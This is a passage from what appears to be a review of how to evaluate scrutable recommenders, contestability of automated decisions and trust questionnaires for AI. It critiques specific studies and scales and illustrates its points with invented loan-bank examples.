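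Using a fictional student lets researchers mark every answer right or wrong, because they know what each page should contain. But people might overlook a false statement in a stranger's profile that they would notice in their own.

In *Evaluating Three Scrutability and Three Privacy User Privileges for a Scrutable User Modelling Infrastructure*, Kyriacou, Davis and Tiropanis (2009) tested a prototype that collected people's profiles from social networks and online shops so that educational systems could use them. They asked a larger group, 107 students, to carry out three scrutability tasks, and compared what the students thought they had done with what they had actually done.

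| Task | Thought they had succeeded | Succeeded | Understood the consequences | Approved of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a profile | 100% | 100% | 77% | 89% |
| Import its contents | 79% | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| Export its contents | 91% | 100% | 60% | 94% |

At least 19% of the students wrongly believed that they had imported their data. Every student approved of the import feature, although it was the one that the fewest could use, so a survey of opinions alone would have made it look like the best of the three. Kyriacou and colleagues define a scrutable model as one that people can inspect and correct, but none of the tasks involved correcting a false entry.

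*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) reports a study of how people correct a music recommender. For five days, 62 people used a recommender that they could adjust by rating songs, giving reasons why a song was a bad choice, or setting general rules such as never playing anything from the 1980s. Half of them first had an extra 15-minute lesson on how the recommender chose songs. This group scored higher than the other on a test of how to adjust it, both straight after the lesson and five days later. The other group's scores did not improve with use, but their confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

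It is less clear that the lesson helped anyone correct the recommender. No playlist is objectively right, so Kulesza and colleagues relied on activity logs and participants' own ratings. Neither the lesson nor people's final level of understanding predicted how satisfied they were with their playlists. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to feel their effort was worthwhile, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in that feeling. Some of the dissatisfaction may have come from missing artists, which no adjustment could fix. Researchers would get firmer evidence if they gave people a goal with a checkable result, such as setting up a station that plays only fast songs from before 1980, and counted how many succeeded.

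### Tests of whether the system responds

Even an easy correction is useful only if it has an effect. In an edit test, researchers change a profile and measure whether the output changes as it should. Most recent edit tests use recommender systems whose user profiles are written in ordinary prose, such as "enjoys slow crime dramas but avoids musicals".

*TEARS* (Penaloza, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to summarize each user's past ratings in about 170 words. The system can base its recommendations on the summary, the ratings or a mixture of the two. The researchers devised three tasks, in which a language model or a fixed phrase supplied all the edits.

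The first task simulates a badly wrong profile. The language model rewrites the summary to swap the user's favourite and least favourite genres, and the researchers measure each genre's prominence in the top 20 recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the system, the prominence of the formerly least favourite genre rose by 0.74 and that of the former favourite fell by 0.47.

The second task tests a small correction. The researchers pick a film that the system ranks between 100th and 500th for a user, and the language model replaces one sentence of the summary with a few words about the film's plot or themes. The film typically rose by tens of places, but a user who looks only at the top 20 would not notice a film moving from 300th to 260th.

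In the third task, a short instruction such as "More action movies" replaces the summary, and the system weights it equally with the user's past ratings. Requests for less of a genre were harder to handle because mentioning the genre tended to bring more of it. Penaloza and colleagues worked around this by subtracting the instruction's effect instead of adding it, so a working product would first have to recognise that a request was negative.

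*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of requests. It used real people's film ratings and simulated edits that asked for more or less of 94 kinds of content (19 genres and 75 content-warning subjects, such as the death of a dog). For each request, the system ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the description. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen film that fits ranks above a randomly chosen film that doesn't, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

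In Zhou and colleagues' standard method, a language model rates each film. Requests for more of a kind of content raised the average score for 89 of the 94 kinds, and requests for less lowered it for 76. The average changes were small, a rise of 0.048 and a fall of 0.027. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies made almost no difference (a fall of 0.001). When they gave the system a list of which films had the relevant content, requests for less lowered the average score by 0.168. Much of the problem was therefore a lack of information about the films. An alternative method, which ranks films by how closely their descriptions resemble the profile, moved the unwanted films up when the request was for less.

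These results probably overstate how well the systems work, because Zhou and colleagues had already excluded 53 content warnings that the language model often misread or refused to write about. The requests that fail may be those from people with a serious reason to avoid a subject.

An edit can also change the output without doing what the user asked. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict a person's film ratings from a written profile of that person. They define scrutability as a direct and meaningful way to inspect and modify how the system represents a user. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) repeated the work and obtained similar accuracy, then tested the effect of editing a profile.

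Ramos and colleagues began with a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies, rewrote it to favour crime thrillers, and had the model rate 330 films, divided equally among romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 points, with about the same increase in all three genres. Crime films climbed fewer than four places on average, which could be chance, and their share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The training data seems to explain these results. It contained only films that people had chosen to watch and review, so the model could predict most ratings from how generously the person rated films and how good the film was. Editing the profile mainly changed the model's estimate of the person's generosity.

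This system would have passed a test that checked only whether predictions changed. Researchers need to compare items whose predictions should change with items whose predictions should not. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that the profiles make the model more scrutable, but their own edit test contradicts this.

### Edits by real users

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), Meta's study of its own product, provides the best evidence that a deployed system responds to its users. Instagram users can see a list of interests the system has inferred about them, remove entries and add new ones. After a user adds an interest, the system searches for matching videos, ranks them higher and reserves some top positions for them.

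On average, 79.6% of the interests a user added brought at least one matching video later the same day. This figure alone is weak evidence of control, because some of those videos would have appeared anyway. Meta therefore switched these features off for randomly chosen users. With all the features off, the share of new interests that brought a matching video the same day was 33.5 percentage points lower. Because the users were chosen at random, the features must have caused the difference. However, the measure counts an interest as successful after a single matching video, and someone who adds "painting" presumably hopes for more than that.

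The evidence on removing interests is harder to interpret. In a separate randomised experiment, suppressed interests were 11.8% less likely to reappear the same day with an additional ranking step than with the existing filter. Guo and colleagues report only this relative change, so the share that reappeared might have fallen from 50% to 44% or from 5% to 4.4%.

They also asked 393 users to check the entries on their lists, and the users rated about 88.5% accurate. Of the entries users rejected, 41% were about things they had watched but weren't interested in. The study doesn't report how many people open or change the list, so it covers the system's response much better than the user actions that come before it.

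*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let people edit the model's rules instead of a profile. Its 43 participants worked with models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from a short chain of conditions. One group could only read the rules, a second could edit them by hand, and a third could edit them with automated help. Participants then predicted the model's output for new cases. With the rules in view, people who had edited the house-price model by hand were right 89.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those who had only read the rules.

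This result is weaker than it looks because the editors were predicting a model they had rewritten. One told the researchers, "I know the rule well because I created it." It is also unclear whether the edits were corrections, because Chen and colleagues trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline from another part, so that the model and the guideline would disagree. The table shows the models' accuracy on each part.

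| Group | Model's original data | Data behind the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with automated help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

The edits brought the model closer to what participants had learned from the guideline but made it less accurate on the original data. They would improve the model if the guideline described the bank's current customers, but make it worse if the guideline only reflected a loan officer's prejudice. A test of whether people can correct a system therefore needs to use something the researcher knows is an error.

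The next table sets out who made the edits in each study and what the study leaves open.

| Study | Who made the edits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Czarkowski and Kay (third version) | Five people playing a fictional student | How many people would look without being asked |
| Kyriacou and colleagues | 107 students | Whether they could correct an error |
| Kulesza and colleagues | 62 people, for their own playlists | Whether their corrections worked |
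| Penaloza and colleagues | A language model or fixed phrases | Whether people would write such edits |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed phrases or a language model | The same |
| Mamie and van den Bergh | The researchers | Whether other edits would do better |
| Guo and colleagues | Instagram users | How many people find and use the list |
| Chen and colleagues | 28 of the 43 participants | Whether the edits were improvements |

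### Planting an error

A bank can test all four steps at once by planting an error. In an invented example, 50 volunteers each receive a fictional applicant's payslips, job contract and access to the applicant's online account. A page in the account lists what the loan model assumes about the applicant, and one entry falsely describes a permanent job as temporary. The researcher has already worked out that the model should approve the application once this entry is corrected.

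| Step | Volunteers | Share of those who reached the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Start the test | 50 | – |
| Open the profile | 40 | 80% |
| Find the false entry | 30 | 75% |
| Correct it | 24 | 80% |
| See the intended change | 18 | 75% |

Of the 50 volunteers, 18 (36%) completed every step. With so few volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, but even the top of that range is far below the 80% the bank claimed in its specification. If the bank reported only the third step, it could advertise that 80% of people who find an error correct it.

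The bank needs to know where it lost people as well as how many. A badly placed link or a vague label may explain the first three losses, and a clearer page might reduce them. The last loss is the system's fault, and better guidance for applicants would not have prevented it. Six volunteers did everything right but the decision stayed the same, perhaps because the model was still using an old copy of the file.

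The researcher can study this last step more thoroughly without volunteers, by submitting the same correction for several hundred test files and counting how many decisions change. This is an edit test like those for films, with the advantage that the right response is known in advance. The other three steps still require volunteers.

Adding two controls would make the test harder to pass by accident. Some volunteers should receive a file with no errors, so the researcher can measure how often people dispute correct entries. The researcher should also correct an irrelevant error, such as a misspelt street name, and check that the score does not change.

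Volunteers who know they are taking part in a test will also look harder than real applicants. In the Tutor field trial, only 29% of students explored the adaptation. If 29% of applicants opened the profile and the other rates stayed the same, end-to-end success would drop to 13%. The other rates might be better, since people who look without being asked are probably more determined. A bank should still count how many real applicants open the profile.

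### What contesting a decision requires

Users know their own tastes best, so a film service has no reason to dispute a user's statement that they dislike musicals. A loan applicant who insists that they will repay has less authority, and the bank may disagree. The applicant therefore needs a way to put their case, someone with the power to change the decision, and an answer.

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design about how explanation and contestation fit together. The experts considered a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the viewpoints of the agency and of a person the algorithm had flagged. Based on the interviews, the researchers distinguish challenges through the courts from challenges through other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. A study that tests only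 an individual complaint form would miss court and collective challenges. The experts also warned that neither explanation nor contestation works if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. A claimant might win an appeal against one fraud flag and still be flagged again the next year under the same policy.

European law treats explanation and contestation as separate rights. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, someone whose loan application is rejected by purely automated means can ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the case about the Austrian phone contract (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of explaining such a decision is to let people use these rights, so an explanation must be good enough to help them contest it.

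Article 22 does not apply where a loan officer genuinely makes the decision with a model's help. Article 86 of the AI Act can also cover these decisions. It gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk system, such as one for credit assessment, to reach a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 does not itself give them a right to have the decision reviewed, so a bank could comply with it and still have no working appeals process.

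### Whether explanations provide grounds for a challenge

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual XAI methods mostly do not help people contest decisions, though many writers have assumed that they do. They start by distinguishing contestation from recourse. An applicant who pays off a debt to be approved next time is seeking recourse and accepts that the refusal was correct, while an applicant who contests the refusal claims that it was wrong when the bank made it.

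The refusal can be wrong by the bank's own standards in two ways. The applicant may be someone who would have repaid, or the facts the bank considers, if accurately recorded and properly weighed, may put the applicant's chance of repaying above the cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations cannot establish either error, even when people's intuitions about what is reasonable are right.

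An explanation can reveal that a model makes errors without showing that it made one in the applicant's case. Suppose a refused applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved an otherwise identical person with €50 less debt. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the error may be approving the other person. Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This is implausible, so the model's estimates are probably off for some similar applications, but not necessarily for this one. Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that almost always settle the decision in similar cases, has the same limitation. Since most models make errors somewhere, the bank can admit all this and still uphold the refusal.

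Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give the bank a reason to change its decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so the bank's method of building models had at least a 30% chance of producing a wrong decision for this person.

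That is a good reason to review the file, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. The 30% describes the method and is not the probability that this refusal was wrong. The bank could reply that most of its models give the same result. The calculation also assumes that the file is accurate and that the bank had no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

The second kind of evidence is an error in the applicant's file that affects the outcome. If the applicant can prove that the bank recorded a debt they do not owe, and the model approves the corrected file, the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and try alternative values.

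The third kind is relevant information missing from the model's inputs. They give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Such evidence can show that a decision was wrong even if the model made the best possible use of its inputs.

The argument is convincing about explanations on their own, but it understates how useful they can be alongside other evidence. Suppose the applicant who would have been approved with €4,000 less debt has a receipt for a €4,000 loan that the bank still lists as unpaid. The receipt shows that the file is wrong, but the applicant needs the counterfactual to know that the bank would have approved the corrected file. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people try out alternative values, which amounts to letting them generate counterfactuals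 for themselves.

They also deliberately leave out challenges to the bank's own standards, though some of the most important objections are of this kind. Kyle Behm would have objected to the employer using the personality test at all, however accurately it scored him. In the Australian welfare case, the mistake was the rule itself, which spread yearly income evenly over the fortnights. An explanation that reveals such a rule lets people object to it even if the system applied it perfectly.

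### Testing an appeals process

One way to assess contestability is to check a system against a list of procedures. Moreira and colleagues (2025) propose a Contestability Assessment Scale, which combines more than twenty criteria into a single score. The score can help an organisation find gaps, but any total can hide a weakness. Good documentation, for example, might make up for an appeals process that seldom changes a decision. To validate the scale, researchers would have to check whether organisations with higher scores reverse more of their wrong decisions.

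The bank can measure that directly by planting errors again. Suppose it sends 40 test appeals through its normal process without telling the reviewers which appeals are tests. In 20, the refusal depended on a false entry, and in the other 20 the refusal was correct. If the reviewers reverse 15 of the first group and 2 of the second, they catch 75% of the errors and wrongly reverse 10% of the correct refusals. The bank needs both figures because reviewers who granted every appeal would catch all the errors but also reverse every correct refusal.

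The bank's reversal rate for real appeals cannot replace this test, because a rate of 5% is as ambiguous as a rate of 60%. If the bank reverses 60% of appeals, its reviewers may be conscientious, its model may be poor, or only people with very strong cases may appeal.

The test is only realistic if ordinary people write the appeals. A compliance officer who knows where the error is will describe it precisely and attach the right document, whereas an applicant has to work from the refusal notice. The bank could give volunteers the notice and the applicant's papers, let half of them consult an adviser, and send their appeals to the reviewers. If the volunteers with an adviser won far more often, the bank would know its process works mainly for people who can get help, as Behm could from his father.

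## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually have to ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. These can show how much a loan officer trusts a bank's model and whether one explanation screen produces more trust than another, but they cannot by themselves show whether that trust is calibrated.

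### The scales in use

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on matching people's trust to what a system can do. Sixteen of them used the field's most popular scale, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. The table compares it with four later scales: Körber's Trust in Automation scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) by Wojton and colleagues, the Trust in AI Scale by Choung and colleagues, and a scale by Hoffman and colleagues.

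| Scale | Items | Made for | What the items cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Automated systems | Trust (7 items) and distrust (5) |
| Körber | 19 | Automated systems | Reliability, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, a general readiness to trust, and trust in the system |
| TOAST | 9 | Automated systems, at first in defence | How well people think they understand the system (4) and how well they expect it to perform (5) |
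| Trust in AI Scale | 11 | AI | "Human-like" trust (benevolence and integrity) and trust in how the system functions |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | Explainable AI | Trust, with items adapted from older scales |

Some papers call Jian's scale the "Trust in Automation Scale", which is almost the same name as Körber's. Readers can tell the two scales apart by the number of items.

Jian's scale goes back to a US Air Force report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998). People rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The scale is popular despite limited original validation. The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, applies 13 checks to each scale, and the paper that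 introduced Jian's scale passed six. The paper didn't define trust, report reliability or test validity. The researchers had tested single words, but it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues later found, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so an average above the midpoint is weak evidence that people trust a system.

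Körber's scale passed eight of the same 13 checks, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions, but the reviewers judged that the scale's items do not capture this. Only two items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", are directly about trust in the system. Others include "The developers take my well-being seriously" and "I have already used similar systems".

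Adding all 19 answers together can therefore mislead. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), total scores rose above baseline with all three explanation formats. But the familiarity subscale also rose, and no explanation can change which systems a person has used before. Seeing the same system a second time probably raised those answers. The total also includes "I was able to understand why things happened", which a good explanation should raise whether or not it affects trust.

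TOAST has a similar problem, since four of its nine items measure perceived transparency. A researcher who used the total score to test whether transparency raises trust would partly be comparing perceived transparency with itself. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) also found that TOAST scores at the end of an experiment did not correlate with how much people had relied on an automated helper.

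The Trust in AI Scale adapts a theory of trust between people. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used it with items such as "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable" and found a correlation of 0.97 between benevolence and integrity. Participants evidently did not distinguish between an AI that means well and one that is honest, and may have been rating the AI's maker instead.

Hoffman's scale is the only one of the five written for explainable AI. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) notes that the scale builds on Jian's and does not by itself measure how an explanation affects trust. To measure that effect, a researcher has to vary the explanation and compare the scores.

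Newer scales for language models also cover feelings. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) separates cognitive from affective trust, and the scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) has four factors, including perceived risk. In the second paper, people who trusted generative AI more also reported stronger tendencies towards addiction to it (a correlation of 0.38), so a high trust score is not necessarily a good result.

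Many researchers ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", instead of using a scale. Wischnewski and colleagues note that this interrupts people less but is less reliable. Using several items partly averages out slips and odd readings of a word. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, the seven trust items on Jian's scale had an alpha of 0.94, which implies that the average correlation between items, and therefore the reliability of a single item, is about 0.69. Three such items would have a reliability of about 0.87.

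### Whether distrust is the opposite of trust

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, because they had found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between them. On this view, a researcher can reverse-score the five distrust items and average all 12 items.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system worked well and the other failed. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, people filled in Jian's scale with the word "system" changed to "AI".

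The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which measures how well a grouping of items into factors, chosen in advance, reproduces the correlations in the data. RMSEA and SRMR measure misfit, so lower is better. CFI measures the improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Criterion | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
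| SRMR | At most .08 | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | At least .95 | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model failed all three criteria. The two-factor model met two of them, but its RMSEA of .103 was far above the researchers' own limit of .06. Separating trust from distrust clearly improves the fit, but it doesn't explain all the structure in the answers. One possible cause is the item "I am familiar with the system", which counts as a trust item even though people can be familiar with a system they distrust.

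Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70. Correcting for the imperfect reliability of the two scores would strengthen it only to about −0.77. Part of the correlation comes from pooling good and bad systems, because the videos pushed trust and distrust in opposite directions. The averages and spreads that Scharowski and colleagues report for each video imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

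Trust and distrust items may form separate groups only because of their wording, as Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people may misread or answer differently. The researchers argue that theory supports the distinction and that the two scores relate differently to emotion. Trust correlated with positive feelings at 0.41, while distrust correlated with them at only −0.17. But people who tend to tick high numbers whatever the statement would produce the same asymmetry. A better test would add negatively worded trust items, such as "I am not confident in the AI". If the answers to these grouped with the answers to distrust items such as "The AI is deceptive", the wording would explain the separation.

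*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also found two factors in Jian's scale, in two studies of 270 people each, but recommends keeping a single score because the 12 items had an alpha of 0.94. That is a poor reason, because a scale can have a high alpha and still measure two related things. If the items vary about equally, the results of Scharowski and colleagues also imply an alpha of about 0.94 for all 12, yet a single factor fitted their data badly. Averaging the trust and distrust items separately, as Scharowski and colleagues advise, has no drawback and keeps information that a single score loses.

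The scale did separate good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 for the good chatbot and 4.81 for the bad one. The results for the cars were similar. However, a chatbot that says the sky is brown is easy to tell from a good one. The bank needs to know whether officers' scores would differ between a model that is right 85% of the time and one that is right 75% of the time, and this experiment did not test such a small difference.

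### Why distrust deserves its own score

Suppose officer F has just joined the bank and has no opinion of the model. F averages 2 on the trust items and 1 on the distrust items. Officer G has used the model for years, and trusts it for salaried applicants but suspects it of treating self-employed ones badly. G averages 5 on the trust items and 5.2 on the distrust items. If the bank reverses the distrust items and averages all 12, both officers score 4.08. F needs experience with the model, but G may have found a fault that the bank should investigate.

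The distrust items also cover accusations of wrongdoing, with words such as "deceptive", "underhanded" and "harmful". A person can think a model is inaccurate without believing any of these. If a new explanation screen raises trust but leaves distrust unchanged, the bank may have persuaded people that the model is competent but not that it is fair. Reporting only the trust score would hide people's remaining suspicion from those who could act on it. Yet a review cited by Scharowski and colleagues found that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust.

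### How a small change can break a scale

Evidence that a scale is valid comes from testing specific wording with specific people in a specific setting. According to an estimate quoted by Scharowski and colleagues, more than half of publications change the questionnaires they borrow, and few then test them again. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers use Jian's scale, warns that altering the components of a validated measure can easily compromise its validity.

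One of Jian's items is "The system provides security". A driver would probably think of safety, but a loan officer might think of collateral, and the officer's rating from 1 to 7 would not reveal the misunderstanding. Changing "The system is reliable" to "The explanation is reliable" changes what people are rating, and an officer may well find the explanations reliable but the model poor. Dropping the five distrust items to save time removes one of the scale's two factors. Even replacing "system" with "AI", as Scharowski and colleagues did, could affect the answers, because people judge the same technology differently under different names.

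Some changes to a questionnaire are unavoidable, and researchers who make them should repeat the factor analysis and the reliability calculation. A study with 40 loan officers is too small for a factor analysis, but its authors can publish the exact wording and the individual answers so that others can combine the answers with data from other studies.

### Why more trust is not an ethical success

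Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust (0.196 in their table, 0.194 in their text). This is weak by the standard they cite, although they call it moderate in their abstract. Explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared). The results also varied between studies by much more than chance would explain. Given the spread they report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

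Even that average is hard to interpret. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, and the two approaches may not measure the same thing. Where participants rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it, some of the correlation may arise only because people who like a system rate everything about it highly.

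Even a much stronger correlation would not show that explanations help. Suppose the bank adds explanations to a model that is wrong about 40% of applicants, and officers' average trust rises from 4 to 5. The correlation would be stronger, but the model's mistakes might harm more applicants. Miller argues that a rise in trust is meaningless unless one knows how trustworthy the system is. Something similar may have happened in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024). When the model was wrong, participants tended to have more confidence in it the more explanation it gave.

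Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. But their analysis counts both as trust, so the pooled correlation does not show how much trust came from informing people and how much from persuading them with selected information.

### Explanations with nothing in them

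A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

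Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten were told, for example, that the app used the mother's details to work out how many calories she needed. The table shows how many people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with each of three statements.

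| Statement (shortened) | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I feel I have understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| The explanations made the algorithm more understandable | 1 | 8 | 9 |

A difference of 2 against 9 is unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups of ten. The study is far too small to show that empty and real explanations work equally well, but it shows how a trust rating can rise for a bad reason. If Eiband and colleagues had compared only the first and last columns, they would have credited the whole increase in trust to the content of the explanations.

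Other studies suggest that the effect of empty explanations has limits. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) points out that in Langer's experiment, the effect vanished when the favour was bigger, while real reasons still helped. People may therefore read a mortgage refusal more critically than a suggestion for lunch. Shymanski and colleagues found that their participants were as satisfied with an AI that gave empty explanations as with one that gave real ones. They also cite an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations raised trust only when they seemed to come from a human.

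Explanations can also lower trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition and reduced it for the most accurate classifier. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) describes an experiment on Eurovision songs in which fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations.

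Adding information to an explanation does not reliably raise trust. The paper on fake news warnings describes a study by Kizilcec (2016) of an automated grading system, in which explaining the procedure tended to raise trust but adding details of the calculation lowered it. Trust ratings thus depend on how an explanation looks and whether it fits people's expectations, as well as on its content. A bank that chose its refusal notice by trust scores alone might well discard the most informative version.

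Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. The bank could give a third of its officers a screen that reads "The model calculated this score because it took the applicant's data into account". If average trust were 3.0 without explanations, 4.0 with the empty screen and 4.1 with the real one, the real explanation's content would account for only 0.1 of the 1.1-point increase.

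### Choosing a scale

Despite their origins, Jian's 12 items are the best default for a single measurement at the end of a study. Scharowski and colleagues have tested them on both good and bad AI, and results can be compared with those of many other studies. Researchers should change only the system's name in the items, and should report trust and distrust separately. Hoffman's scale is reasonable for comparing results with earlier XAI studies that used it.

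The full 12-item scale is too long for tracking trust as it changes, for instance after every tenth loan file. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item short form, on which people rate how confident they are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short form distinguished better from worse systems much as the full scale did. It contains no distrust items, so participants should also complete the full scale at the end. A single question is defensible only where even three would disrupt the task.

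Körber's scale is more useful for finding out why people trust a system. If officers rate the developers highly and the model's reliability poorly, the bank knows that much of their trust comes from the supplier's reputation. The Trust in AI Scale can be used similarly for chatbots that people treat as having intentions, and TOAST can be used to compare how well operators think they understand a system with how well they expect it to perform. For all these uses, the separate scores should be reported without a total.

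Refused applicants had no choice about whether the model was used, so questions about trust suit them poorly. They can still say whether they find it deceptive or harmful. The bank could measure this with Jian's five distrust items, after asking a few applicants to explain in their own words what each item means.

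## Measuring whether trust matches what the system deserves

To find out whether loan officers trust a model too much, a bank has to compare their trust with the model's performance. It also has to test models that perform at different levels, as Miller argues, because an explanation that makes people trust every model would look like a success in a study that used only a good model.

### Varying how good the system is

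In the studies Miller recommends, researchers vary how well the system performs and measure trust at each level. Good explanations should raise trust in a system that is better than people thought and lower it in one that is worse. The bank could make a worse version of its loan model by adding random errors to the output, and divide its officers into four groups so that each version is tested with and without explanations. If the explanations work, the difference in trust between the two versions should be larger among officers who see explanations than among those who don't.

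Miller adds that participants need a task with measurable results and something to lose, such as a bonus that depends on their performance. A small bonus creates a real risk, but Miller warns against drawing conclusions about high-stakes decisions from such studies.

Officers could also work with both versions. The researcher could then compare each person with themselves, which matters because some people are more trusting than others whatever the system. But the order of the versions can distort the result. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which people judged a system that had dropped from 100% to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that had stayed at 80%. Half the officers should therefore start with the worse version.

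Random errors are convenient, but they are unlike most real faults. A loan officer may quickly notice a model that approves a few bankrupt applicants at random, but never notice one that consistently underrates the self-employed. The worse version should therefore have a fault that the bank fears. Its explanations should be generated from that version, because explanations of the original model would describe reasoning that did not produce the new output.

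Field studies can measure the effect of explanations on trust even if researchers are unable to vary the system's trustworthiness, though Miller thinks otherwise. One design Miller describes, from Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), varies quality from case to case within a single system, and real systems already vary in this way. If the bank's model does better on salaried applicants than on self-employed ones, a researcher can ask officers how much they trust it on each group. This would be weaker than evidence from an experiment, because officers might distrust the model on self-employed applicants for reasons unrelated to its record.

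### Gaps and discrimination

Suppose officers answer the question "Out of 100 outputs from this model, how many do you expect to be right?" They answer it for two models, one 90% accurate and one 60% accurate. Accuracy is the benchmark here, the measure of what each model deserves. Three calculations then describe how well trust matches it:

- signed gap = trust − benchmark
- absolute gap = the size of the signed gap, ignoring its sign
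- discrimination = trust in the better system − trust in the worse one

A positive signed gap means over-trust and a negative one means under-trust. The table gives invented results.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 90% model | 78 | 80 |
| Trust in the 60% model | 60 | 75 |
| Average trust | 69 | 77.5 |
| Signed gaps | −12 and 0 | −10 and +15 |
| Mean absolute gap | 6 | 12.5 |
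| Discrimination | 18 | 5 |

These explanations raised trust in the worse model by 15 points and in the better one by only 2, so officers' trust matched the models' actual performance less closely and they could barely tell the models apart. A researcher who reported only average trust would count the explanations as a success.

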